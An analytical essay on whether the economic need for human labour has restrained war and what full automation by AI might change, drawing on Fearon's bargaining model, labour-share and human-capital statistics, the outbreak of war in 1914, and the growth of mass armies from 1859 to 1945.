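# Human labour, economic interdependence and war, and what AI would change

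## The argument and its four parts

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers and economists have argued that commerce and industry make war less attractive. The modern version rests on human work. States whose people live by making and trading things lose income when they fight, and a conqueror gains little from skilled people who will not cooperate. Governments depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse, and men with decent wages are harder to recruit into an armed group. If human work does restrain war in these ways, artificial intelligence that replaces that work could remove the restraint. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do all economically and militarily important work more cheaply than people.

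Has the need for human labour limited war, and would war become more common or more destructive if that need went away? Some historians would firmly answer no to the first question, because industrial workforces also armed and fed the armies in the largest wars ever fought.

### Four claims and an objection

People who make this argument often run several claims together. Any one of them can be true while the others are false.

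The trade argument is that states avoid war because they would lose the gains from exchange. A café owner and the only coffee roaster in town may quarrel for months over late deliveries without going to court, because a lawsuit would leave the café without coffee and the roaster without its best customer. Economic interdependence is a relation like this, in which each side would lose income or supplies if the exchange stopped. The opportunity cost of war is whatever a state or a person gives up by fighting, such as trade, investment or wages.

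According to the conquest argument, a conqueror gains little where most wealth lies in people's skills and cooperation. Someone who seizes a gravel pit gets the gravel, but someone who seizes a hairdressing salon gets only some chairs and mirrors, because the hairdressers can work elsewhere and keep their customers. The population of a conquered country can't all leave like that, but some skilled people can, and those who stay can work slowly or badly.

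The consent argument is that governments are also restrained by their own people, because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers who can refuse. A restaurant owner, for example, hesitates over a plan that all the cooks hate, because they could walk out. If the kitchen were fully automated, the owner would not need cooks or their agreement.

The wage argument is about an individual's decision whether to join an armed group. On this argument, higher wages reduce internal conflict because people have more income to lose by joining. A twenty-year-old with steady work on a building site gives up his wages if he joins a gang, while his unemployed cousin would give up very little.

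The capacity objection to these claims is that industrial labour also supplied the men, weapons and taxes that made wars larger. Similarly, two neighbours on good salaries have more to lose from a lawsuit over a fence, but they can also afford to keep it going for ten years, while two poor neighbours would have to stop at the first lawyer's bill.

The claims depend on human labour to different degrees. The conquest, consent and wage arguments depend on it directly, because if workers were no longer needed, they would have little to withhold and recruits would have little to give up. The trade argument could survive, since two fully automated economies might still need each other's ores, chips or electricity and would still lose by cutting off the exchange. The capacity objection gives no assurance that automation would make wars smaller. AI would move both production and fighting from labour-intensive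 methods, which use many workers for each unit of output, to capital-intensive ones, which use much equipment and few workers. Armies would then no longer need millions of recruits, which would remove one of the old limits on their size.

### From Montesquieu to AI

Montesquieu gave the trade argument its classic form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He reasoned that peace is the natural effect of trade, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. He did not think commerce united individuals in the same way.

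Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795) contains two of the four claims. One is that the "spirit of commerce" sooner or later takes hold of every nation and cannot coexist with war. The other, an early consent argument, is that citizens who must agree to a war will hesitate because they will have to fight in it and pay for it, whereas a monarch who treats the state as his property can go to war without giving up any of his pleasures. Kant's citizens refuse through a constitution, and the labour version adds that they can refuse by withholding work, even where they cannot vote.

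The economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing around the end of the First World War, shifted the emphasis from trade to industry. He held that industrial life absorbs the energies that older societies put into fighting and leaves people with "an unwarlike disposition". Norman Angell had argued a few years before 1914 that conquest could no longer be profitable. The wage argument is more recent and comes mostly from economists who study crime and civil war.

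None of these writers had to think about an economy that could do without workers. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and other AI researchers considered such an economy. They argued that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, and that AI could weaken this dependence. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) approaches AI from international relations and asks how automated forces would change the calculations of two states that might fight.

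### The bargaining model of war

The standard form of that calculation is what political scientists call the bargaining model of war, and the usual reference is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). The paper starts by asking why states fight at all. Whatever settlement two states reach after a war, they could have agreed to it beforehand and spared the lives and property that the war destroyed.

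Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 15 and B 20, whoever won.

A's expected return from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 after subtracting its cost of 15, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 45. B would win with probability 0.4, so fighting is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to B. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 20, which means A gets less than 80. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, which here are those that give A between 45 and 80.

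With the whole prize set at 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the two *c*'s are the costs of war to each side. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, 35 points in the example. It doesn't depend on A's chance of winning, so a stronger A gets a better deal but the range stays just as wide. If the costs of war fall to 3 and 4, the range shrinks to between 57 and 64, seven points wide.

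The trade and conquest arguments can both be stated in terms of this range. Lost trade adds to the costs of war and widens the range from either end. The conquest argument concerns the value of winning. If A could extract only half the province's worth after conquering it, its expected return would fall to 30 − 15 = 15, and the range would stretch from 15 to 80. For a related reason, Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so that two states with little to gain from beating each other count as facing high costs even if a war would do neither much damage.

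The consent argument fits less well, because the model treats each state as a single person. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, and he calls such mechanisms very important in practice before setting them aside. They are easy to add to the model. Suppose A's ruler feels only 3 of the 15 that war costs the country. The ruler will then reject any offer below 57, although the country as a whole would be better off accepting 46 than fighting. According to the consent argument, a ruler who needs people's work and service has to count something closer to the full 15.

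The model alone does not imply that wars become more common when the losses from fighting shrink. With a range of 57 to 64, A and B can still settle on 60 and both do better than they would by fighting, although settling now saves them a combined seven points instead of 35. For war to break out, something has to stop them from finding a deal or keeping it. Fearon's two main candidates are hidden information and promises that nobody can trust.

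Hidden information is more likely to prevent a deal when war costs less. Suppose A has weapons that B does not know about, so that A's true chance of winning is 0.6 while B believes it to be 0.5. If war costs A 15 and B 20, A insists on at least 45 and B will concede up to 70, so they can still agree. If war costs A 3 and B 4, A insists on at least 57 and B will concede no more than 54, so the same ten-point mistake rules out any deal. A could tell B the truth, but B has good reason to doubt it, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Lindsay adds that a weapon which works by surprise is a poor bargaining tool, because showing it gives the other side time to prepare a defence.

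The trouble with promises arises even when both sides know everything. Let A be the rising power, with a 0.6 chance of winning this year and 0.8 next year, and let war cost A 3 and B 4. Next year's range for A's share will run from 77 to 84, so B can then expect 23 at best, while fighting today is worth 36 to B. A can promise to stay content with 60, but B knows that nothing will hold A to that promise next year. B may therefore attack now, while its chance of winning is still 0.4. At the old costs of 15 and 20, the problem goes away. This year's range runs from 45 to 80 and next year's would run from 65 to 100, so a share of 70 for A lies inside both. A could not credibly threaten war next year to get more than 70, because a war would bring it only 65. (This example leaves out any concessions A might make this year to keep B from attacking, which can preserve peace if the shift is small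 or slow.) Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining failure to this mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can lead to breakdown and war.

When the costs of war fall, the range narrows, and a smaller misjudgement or shift in the balance of power can lead to war. This is the most defensible argument that automation could lead to war between states, but it requires both that such a misjudgement or shift occurs and that automation lowers the costs of war. The second condition is far from certain. Machines keep a state's own soldiers out of danger, but Lindsay notes that they also make it easier to destroy the other side's forces, which raises costs and could widen the range again.

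Some of the model's assumptions are debatable. It assumes that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. It also assumes that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that many disputes are all-or-nothing, since states can offer money or trade one issue against another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He concedes that nationalism has made land much harder to trade than it was for eighteenth-century princes. The model also doesn't explain how long a war lasts or how many people it kills, because it treats the losses from fighting as fixed from the start.

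### How much income and wealth rests on work

If human labour is the restraint, it helps to know labour's share of the economy. Two statistics, one for income and one for wealth, give a rough estimate.

Labour's share of national income is the part of a year's output that goes to people for their work. *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (Our World in Data, 2026) describes the international measure, which counts employees' wages and salaries, their employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that is treated as payment for work. By this measure, labour received 52.6 percent of world GDP in 2025, down from 53.0 percent in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. This small drop is worth about $196 a year per worker, adjusted for price differences between countries. The share rose in Central and Southern Asia.

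The American decline is much steeper. Labour's share of income in American business outside farming fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported a record low for the US labour share in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is the total of all incomes earned in the economy. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year under 50 percent since records began in 1929. Because these numbers cover different things, the difference between 52.8 and 49.6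 percent does not show a fall within a few months.

Most of the decline in American workers' share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). A lower share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, because profits can grow faster than wages, as International Business Times points out. The statistic is also limited as evidence about the consent argument, because a government may badly need people who are paid little. The engineers who run a power grid take home a tiny part of national income, but most of the rest of the economy would stop without them.

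Human capital is the economic value of people's skills, which statisticians usually measure as expected future earnings. In the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), it made up 60.2 percent of the world's wealth in 2020, the last year the report covers. The rest was produced capital such as factories and roads, natural capital such as forests and oil, and net foreign assets.

| Countries, by income | Human capital as % of total wealth, 1995 | 2020 |
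| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Lower middle income | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| Upper middle income | 52.8 | 60.9 |
| High income, OECD members | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| High income, others | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| World | 61.2 | 60.2 |

The world figure hardly changed in 25 years, while the figure for the poorest countries rose from under a third to about half. If the conquest argument is right, those countries should have become less rewarding to conquer.

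The World Bank bases its estimate on surveys in 151 countries. It calculates what people of each age, sex and level of education earn, and assumes that a 30-year-old man will earn at 50 what 50-year-old men with the same schooling earn today. It adjusts for the chance of dying or being out of work, counts earnings only up to age 65, and discounts future earnings at 4 percent a year. A 30-year-old who earned a steady $10,000 a year until 65 would add about $187,000 to the estimate before the adjustment for death and unemployment. The method excludes unpaid work such as childcare, so it understates women's human capital especially.

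An occupier can tax wages, so the World Bank's 60 percent figure is not the share of wealth beyond a conqueror's reach. The historical cases show how much occupiers have managed to take. The figure is also based on today's wages and assumes that they neither grow nor collapse. If machines drove wages down, human capital in these accounts would fall too, even if people kept all their skills. The figure shows how much of the world's wealth depends on employers continuing to want people, but it is not evidence that they will.

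### How often, how large and of what kind

The historical evidence is easy to misread because "less war" can mean several things. Wars may start less often, they may stay smaller, or fighting may shift from wars between states to wars within them.

If one century had twenty wars that killed 50,000 people each, and the next had two wars that killed ten million each, wars would have become ten times rarer while total deaths rose from one million to twenty million. The trade argument could be right about the second century, since most quarrels ended without fighting, but the capacity objection could also be right. Whether industry appeared to have made the world more peaceful would depend on whether a writer counted wars or deaths.

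The trade and conquest arguments mainly concern whether wars between states begin. The consent argument also concerns how long they last, because soldiers and workers can refuse to take part at the outset and can mutiny or strike later. It covers internal conflict too, since a government that needs its people has a reason not to shoot them. The wage argument applies to conflict inside states, so a war between two governments that can conscript whoever they like is not a good test of it. The capacity objection concerns the size of wars, and it could hold even if wars became rare.

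War between states can also increase while civil war decreases, or the reverse. Falling wages might fill the ranks of rebel groups in a decade when no government attacks another, and a government with automated forces might crush rebellions quickly while becoming readier to threaten its neighbours. A single case rarely tests more than one part of the argument. The outbreak of war in Europe in 1914, for example, is evidence about whether close trading partners fight, while the millions of deaths over the next four years show what industrial states could do once they had started.

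## Europe in 1914: close trading partners go to war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised its army in support of Serbia. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August, after German troops entered Belgium. In 1913 Germany had done almost a third of its foreign trade with Britain, France and Russia, so the war is a difficult case for the argument that trade discourages war.

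### What Angell and Bloch claimed

Many accounts of 1914 make fun of Norman Angell, the British journalist who supposedly proved that war was impossible just before it broke out. *Saving the City*, a review in the London Review of Books of a history of the 1914 financial crisis, criticizes him more mildly, for assuming that the threat of such a crisis would keep states from fighting.

In a preface added in 1913 to *The Great Illusion* (1910), Angell described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". In a letter of March 1913, quoted by War on the Rocks, he called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* likewise explains that Angell thought war irrational, not impossible, and believed that popular mistakes about power kept it going.

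Angell reasoned that modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, so a conqueror who confiscates property destroys the confidence that credit depends on. Because banks lend across borders, the damage spreads to the conqueror's own economy. The conqueror could avoid this damage by respecting property, but would then gain nothing by winning. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), he also held that wealth lies in individuals rather than in territory, which is very close to the conquest argument.

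The outbreak of war counts against Angell's hope that people who understood his economic argument would give up fighting, but it does not refute the argument itself. After Austria-Hungary declared war, he campaigned unsuccessfully for eight days to keep Britain neutral.

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway magnate, published six volumes on future war at the end of the 1890s. In *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, he called war between the great powers "impossible", meaning that they could not fight each other without destroying themselves. His case began with the magazine rifle, which fired several shots without reloading and could kill at a mile. With smokeless powder, soldiers would fall without seeing who had shot them. After an early slaughter, neither army would be able to reach the other, while their costs rose and the industries paying for them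 broke down. Famine and bankruptcy would then decide the war. Herrmann (2016), in *The Great War*, credits Bloch with foreseeing the trench stalemate and the later revolts against governments that could not make peace.

In *Capitalism at War*, Harrison (2012) calls Angell and Bloch "both right and wrong". The costs of war were unprecedented, but the major industrial economies bore them for years without collapsing. Harrison adds that the costs of not fighting, and of not being ready to fight, had risen even faster.

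### Trade and credit among the future enemies

In the years before the war, exports and imports together equalled 38 percent of gross national product in Germany, 52 percent in Britain and 54 percent in France. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012), the main modern defence of the trade argument, gives these figures, along with estimates of how much each pair of countries traded in 1913.

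| Future enemies | % of the first country's trade | % of the second country's trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany and Russia | 13.5 | 45.5 |
| Germany and Britain | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Germany and France | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Austria-Hungary and Britain | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Austria-Hungary and France | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Credit also tied these countries together. The London Stock Exchange handled a third of all the securities traded in the world, according to the London Review of Books. Sterling bills, which were promises to pay in London, usually within three months, financed about half of world trade. More than seventy foreign banks had branches in London. German investors also financed iron mines in the French region of Longwy-Briey, which the German army later occupied.

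The panic began when news of the Austrian ultimatum spread on 24 July; the assassination had caused much less alarm, according to NatWest Group's *August 1914*. The exchanges in Vienna and Budapest decided to close on 26 July, and those in Berlin and St Petersburg had followed by 29 July. Shares in Rio Tinto, the copper company, fell 24 percent in ten days. Paris called in its credits from Germany and Russia, according to a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3 to 4 percent on 30 July and to 8 percent the next day, History Today reports. The London exchange also closed on 31 July, for the first time in its 113 years. Almost every country had a financial crisis of some kind, according to Bank Underground's *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker of Last Resort* (2019), and more than thirty suspended some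 debt payments.

This was much like the collapse of credit that Angell had described, though no German army had reached Britain. But the British government contained it within weeks. The Bank of England offered to take £120 million of unsaleable assets from the banks. The banks reopened on 7 August without a run, and the government could then borrow from them to pay for the war.

The leaders of Austria-Hungary and Germany could see that war was bad for business before they declared it, whatever else they misjudged. Vienna's stock exchange had shut before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Berlin's had shut before Germany declared war on Russia.

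### Why the losses did not prevent the war

Perhaps leaders saw the losses and cared more about something else. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, fits this description. On 23 July he warned the Austrian ambassador that a war among four great powers could bring down European credit and industry. On 3 August he told the House of Commons that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside, because a continental war would wreck its trade anyway. In a bargaining model, a state's costs of fighting should include only the losses it could avoid by staying out, so by 3 August most of Britain's expected trade losses no longer counted.

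In Germany the competing concern was Russian rearmament. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming, which he expected to happen in two or three years. This is the problem of shifting power that Powell describes. Gartzke and Lupu doubt that it applies, since Germany was a rising power. German industry was indeed rising, but Moltke was comparing Germany's army with Russia's.

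The trade at stake was also worth less than the table suggests. Germany's trade with Britain, France and Russia came to roughly 12 percent of its national product (32 percent of its total trade, which was 38 percent of national product). If Germany could have replaced all of it on terms a fifth worse, it would have lost about 2.5 percent of national product. The British blockade made replacement harder than that, but the trade was still worth less than its volume suggests. *Commerce and Conflict* (2015), using new data on wartime trade, found that countries switched to other suppliers and customers, and that the cost of switching was small compared with the other costs of the war. Those other costs, including casualties, did not prevent the war either, yet few people conclude that governments are indifferent to casualties.

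The popular alternative explanation, that leaders expected a short war and so only a brief interruption of trade, can be at most part of the answer. Germany's war plan did aim to defeat France in about six weeks, and optimism about the war's length may have made the decision easier for some ministers. But Moltke, the general in charge of the plan, had told the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be long and exhausting, and in late July 1914 he warned the chancellor that it could ruin European civilisation for decades.

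There is better evidence that each side made a different mistake, expecting the other to back down. Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909 and told France during the Balkan crisis of 1912 that it would not fight for Serbia. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, reasoned that firm support for Austria would keep Russia quiet. Russian officials believed that Germany and Austria would relent if Russia pushed hard enough. Gartzke and Lupu compare this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. They add that interdependence made the mistake more likely, because each side knew how much the other would lose in a war. This is a weakness in the trade argument. Larger expected losses from war widen the bargaining range, but they can also tempt both sides to hold out for a better deal within it.

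It may also matter that traders did not make the decision to go to war. The historian Joachim Remak, whom Gartzke and Lupu quote, ranked businessmen among the strongest advocates of peace in 1914. Emperors, ministers and generals made the decisions in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, and their positions did not depend on export orders. But much the same kind of people had ruled Germany in 1911, when it sent a gunboat to Agadir to challenge French control of Morocco. French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell and German financiers asked for calm. Germany backed down, although its weak navy and its allies' lack of interest in Morocco also played a part. In 1914 French lenders withdrew their loans again and the Berlin exchange closed, but Germany went to war anyway. Financiers could apparently influence the Kaiser's government over Morocco, but not when the survival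 of its main ally was at stake.

### Was the trade in the wrong places?

Gartzke and Lupu argue that interdependence discouraged war where it existed. The war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which by then probably traded little with each other. Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906, in a dispute known as the Pig War, and Serbia found other buyers.

To test the idea, they look at crises from 1871 onwards, not just the one that led to the world war. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda, in East Africa, in 1898. France and Germany had two crises over Morocco, and in 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats by mistake. None of these led to war. In the Balkans, where countries traded much less with one another, there were wars in the 1870s, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. On this account, Germany and Russia made their threats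 believable by tying themselves more closely to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. These allies had the least to lose from war, so they could then draw in countries that stood to lose far more.

This is a good answer to the claim that one war refutes the trade argument, but it is weaker as positive evidence for that argument. The Balkans differed from western Europe in other ways, above all in the collapse of Ottoman rule, which left territory for neighbours to fight over. Disputes over distant places such as Fashoda are also easier to settle than disputes over neighbouring land. Russia appears in both the closely connected and the loosely connected groups of countries, which makes the pattern harder to test. Germany and Russia, whose decisions turned a Balkan war into a European one, traded more with each other than any other pair of future enemies. Gartzke and Lupu accept that they cannot show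 conclusively that interdependence "worked" in 1914.

They find some further support in the choices of other countries. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all traded heavily and stayed neutral, while most of the European states that joined later, such as Bulgaria and Romania, were less connected. Spain is an exception, since it traded little but stayed neutral. The Danes and the Dutch also had an obvious military reason to avoid fighting Germany.

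The political scientist Dale Copeland explains the outbreak of war in 1914 by what leaders expected from future trade. Under his trade-expectations theory, dependence restrains a state that expects to keep trading, but it can push a state towards war if its leaders expect to lose vital markets or supplies. Copeland argues that German leaders feared other empires would close their markets to a growing industrial country. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, finds the general idea sensible but has doubts about both the theory and the research design.

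The trade figures only partly fit Copeland's theory. *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (Econbrowser, 2024) takes them from an article of July 1914. Between 1900 and 1911, the British empire, Russia, France and Italy's combined share of German exports fell from 48.1 to 38.0 percent, while their share of German imports rose slightly, from 42.1 to 43.7 percent. Germany was finding customers elsewhere but still relied on possible enemies for supplies, which could have worried its leaders. Rising tariffs between Germany and Russia also support the theory. But in July 1914 German leaders were arguing mostly about Serbia, alliances and mobilisation, so the theory explains their long-term anxiety better than their decision to fight that summer.

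Mulligan and Levy, in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, take a position between these views. They think interdependence made a general war more costly and gave states peaceful ways to influence each other, but also helped create the conditions that made such a war more likely after 1911. That seems about right. Trade probably helped prevent some earlier wars, but it was too weak to prevent the one in 1914.

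### The strike that did not happen

Conditions in 1914 favoured an attempt by workers to stop a war by refusing to work or serve. Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary needed millions of conscripts, and railwaymen to move them. In 1907 the Second International, a federation of socialist parties, had called on workers to do all they could to prevent war, though it did not commit them to a general strike. The main French union federation had promised one. The German Social Democrats had won about a third of the vote in 1912, more than any other party.

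In late July socialists held large demonstrations against war, but most of them dropped their opposition within days. German unions called off strikes on 2 August, and on 4 August the Social Democratic deputies voted as a bloc for war loans. The French government had a list of militants to arrest on mobilisation but decided the arrests were unnecessary. French planners had feared that up to 13 percent of conscripts would stay away, but only about 1.5 percent did. The British Labour Party also backed the war, and Ramsay MacDonald resigned as its leader in parliament. Socialist deputies in Russia and Serbia refused to vote for war funds, but they were too few to matter.

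Patriotism is part of the explanation, but workers who wanted to strike against the war also faced a practical problem. If French railwaymen stopped the trains while German ones kept them running, the strike would help the German army reach Paris. German workers had the same fear about Russia, whose government they hated more than their own. Workers in each country could strike safely only if they trusted workers in the other countries to strike at the same time, and they had no way to arrange that in a week.

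Governments still took the risk of refusal seriously. Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, the German chancellor, wanted Russia to mobilise first, partly so that the Social Democrats would see Germany as the country under attack. His need for workers and soldiers affected how he presented the war and, to a small extent, when Germany entered it, but it did not stop him from risking war. This weakens the consent argument, because the people whom governments needed most could have refused and mostly chose not to. Many did refuse in Russia in 1917 and in Germany in 1918, but only after years of hunger and casualties, and their refusal helped to end the war in each country.

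## Railways, factories and mass armies, 1859 to 1945

Napoleon had about 800,000 soldiers on paper in 1812, while France had more than five million in 1918, over 15 percent of its population. Industrial workers made most of that growth possible, because they ran the railways, filled the shells, paid the taxes and then served in the regiments. The capacity objection is strongest here, because although governments may have needed workers more than ever by 1914, those workers also enabled them to wage war on a larger scale than ever.

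### Feeding a million men

As Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage explain in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), armies since antiquity had mostly lived off the land they crossed, so local harvests limited their size. Napoleon's armies, famous for their speed, moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

Rough arithmetic shows why wagons could not feed a mass army far from its depot. A million men who each eat a kilogram of food a day need 1,000 tonnes daily. If a four-horse wagon carries one tonne and the depot is ten days away, the army needs 20,000 wagons on the road at any time, including those returning empty. Their 80,000 horses would eat nearly as much as the soldiers. A few goods trains a day could deliver the same amount of food.

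France made the first significant military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. Railways were crucial in the American Civil War and in 1870, when Prussia's better network helped it mobilise faster and in greater numbers than France. The telegraph let generals command armies this large, and factories made enough rifles and shells to arm them.

### Army sizes since 1600

To measure the effect, Onorato and colleagues collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it was a great power. They left out reserves, colonial troops and police. The first two columns of figures below are averages for years in which a country was at war. The last column shows how often the great powers were at war.

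| Century | Average armed forces | % of population | % of great-power years at war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 | 65 |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 | 60 |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 | 25 |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 | 23 |

The early figures are unreliable. Governments tended to exaggerate the size of their armies, and the *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* lists usable numbers for only six years of Sweden's century as a great power. But no plausible correction would remove the jump in the twentieth century, which comes mainly from the two world wars.

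The researchers then looked for lasting changes at three dates: 1789, for the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms; 1859, for railways; and 1970, for modern cruise missiles. They used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and compared each country with itself over time.

| Change after | Armed forces | Share of population, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
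| 1789 | −24,000 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.3 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 |
| 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 |

Many things besides railways changed around 1859, so a second test used the length of each country's track. Every additional 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and a trend over time. Controlling for track length reduced the jump in army size after 1859 to 219,000, which was no longer statistically significant. Railways account less well for the change in the share of people in uniform, since track and missiles leave 1.2 of the 2.1 percentage points unexplained, and that remainder is still statistically significant.

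States that wanted big armies might have built more railways for that purpose, in which case the railways would be a result of their military plans. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing earlier research showing that governments which expected conflict tended to nationalise their railways, but that nationalised networks then grew more slowly than private ones. They also compare the British army with the British navy, which could not use trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. They don't call the correlation definitive evidence of their mechanism, and they are right not to, because countries with a lot of track also had a lot of coal, steel and engineering workshops, and the effects of railways are hard to separate from those of industry in general. This hardly matters for the capacity objection,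 since industrial workers supplied all of these.

Larger armies also changed who had to fight. Paying millions of men a market wage would have required very high taxes, so states conscripted them. Conscription was not new, but previously the rich could usually buy a substitute or claim an exemption. Austria-Hungary closed most of these loopholes in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Italy in 1907. Prussia had officially done so in 1813, though well-off families still found ways to avoid service. Longer railway networks were associated with universal conscription, but not with conscription in general.

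### War deaths and the case for nationalism

The usual evidence that industrial capitalism made war deadlier is the Soviet demographer Boris Urlanis's table of deaths in European wars. Harrison reproduces the table to criticise it.

| Period | Deaths (millions) | Deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1600–1699 | 3.3 | 33,000 |
| 1700–1788 | 3.9 | 44,000 |
| 1789–1897 | 6.8 | 62,000 |
| 1898–1959 | more than 40 | about 700,000 |

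Harrison objects that the table omits most other violence, from murder to civil strife, and that it hides how much more peaceful the second half of the twentieth century was than the first. In a later version, Harrison adds that more people died violently in this period because more people were alive. That may be true of violence in general, but it can't explain this table, because Europe's population grew perhaps fivefold between the seventeenth century and the early twentieth, while annual war deaths grew about twentyfold. Urlanis's choice of periods is a more serious problem. The last period is short and contains both world wars, while the one before it averages the Napoleonic Wars with eighty quieter years.

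Cederman, Warren and Sornette, in *Testing Clausewitz* (2011), count deaths more carefully and reach a different conclusion about the cause. They list 118 wars between 1495 and 1997 that involved a major power. The Second World War accounts for about half of the battle deaths, which makes averages of little use, so they look at how quickly wars become rarer as they become larger. Among wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, the chance of more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −α. They estimate α at 0.65 before 1789 and 0.35 afterwards. These values imply that about 5 percent of such wars would kill more than a million soldiers in the earlier period and about 20 percent in the later one.

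To date the change, they compared the 75 years before each possible date with the 75 years after it. The difference was statistically significant at the 95 percent level only for dates between 1780 and 1790. They attribute the change to nationalism, by which they mean a state's ability to persuade ordinary people that they belong to a nation and should fight for it. The more soldiers one state mobilises, the more it alarms its neighbour, and the easier it becomes for the neighbour to persuade its own people to enlist. National loyalty strengthens this feedback.

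In their model, a state's army *S*₁ grows at a rate proportional to (*S*₁/*N*₁)ᵇ × (*S*₂/*N*₂)ᶜ, where *N*₁ is the state's population and *S*₂ and *N*₂ are the enemy's army and population. If deaths are proportional to the soldiers mobilised and fighting can break out at any point in the build-up, α equals *b* + *c* − 1, so *b* + *c* must have fallen from 1.65 to 1.35. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result, so with 1 percent of each population in uniform, both armies would grow about four times as fast as before, other things being equal.

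Cederman and colleagues also divided the deaths by world population and by world income per head, and the date of the break did not change. Railways alone cannot easily explain that date, because military railways were still new in 1865, 75 years after 1790. But the evidence for the date is thin. Only six wars on their list that began between 1790 and 1865 killed 10,000 soldiers or more, and the list counts all the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, with 2.5 million deaths, as one of the six.

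The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because one counts deaths over a whole war and the other counts soldiers in a single year. The French army doubled from its earlier peak of 364,000 in 1747 to 732,000 in 1794, but by 1797 it had returned to an ordinary share of the population. A government that keeps replacing its losses for two decades can lose an enormous number of men from an army of moderate size. Onorato and colleagues also find that literacy, their rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where the railway network was extensive. Patriotism probably made men willing to serve, and trains made it possible to send and feed millions of them at once.

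Neither explanation offers much support for the consent argument, which depends on people sometimes refusing when they can. But nationalism made refusal less likely just as governments came to need more people.

### Why farming empires ran out first

Britain and Germany each spent an average of 2.6 percent of national output on their armed forces between 1870 and 1913, and France spent 3.7 percent. During the First World War, France and Germany devoted half or more of their output to fighting, while Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire devoted less than a third. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States devoted half or more, and Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union reached 60 or even 70 percent for short periods.

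Harrison traces the early lead of the commercial economies to the Dutch Republic and England, where rulers submitted to the law in their dealings with creditors and taxpayers. Rich people then became more willing to pay taxes and to lend. A wage economy also helped, because a state can tax money wages more easily than grain that a family grows and eats.

Food was the bigger difference. In Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Turkey, food became scarce well before weapons and ammunition did, according to VoxEU's *The role of economic factors*. When a government switched its factories to weapons, the factories made fewer boots, ploughs and lamps for farmers to buy. Peasants had less reason to sell their grain, so they ate it or fed it to animals, and the towns went hungry. British farms, which produced for the market, responded to wartime prices and controls by growing more cereals and potatoes.

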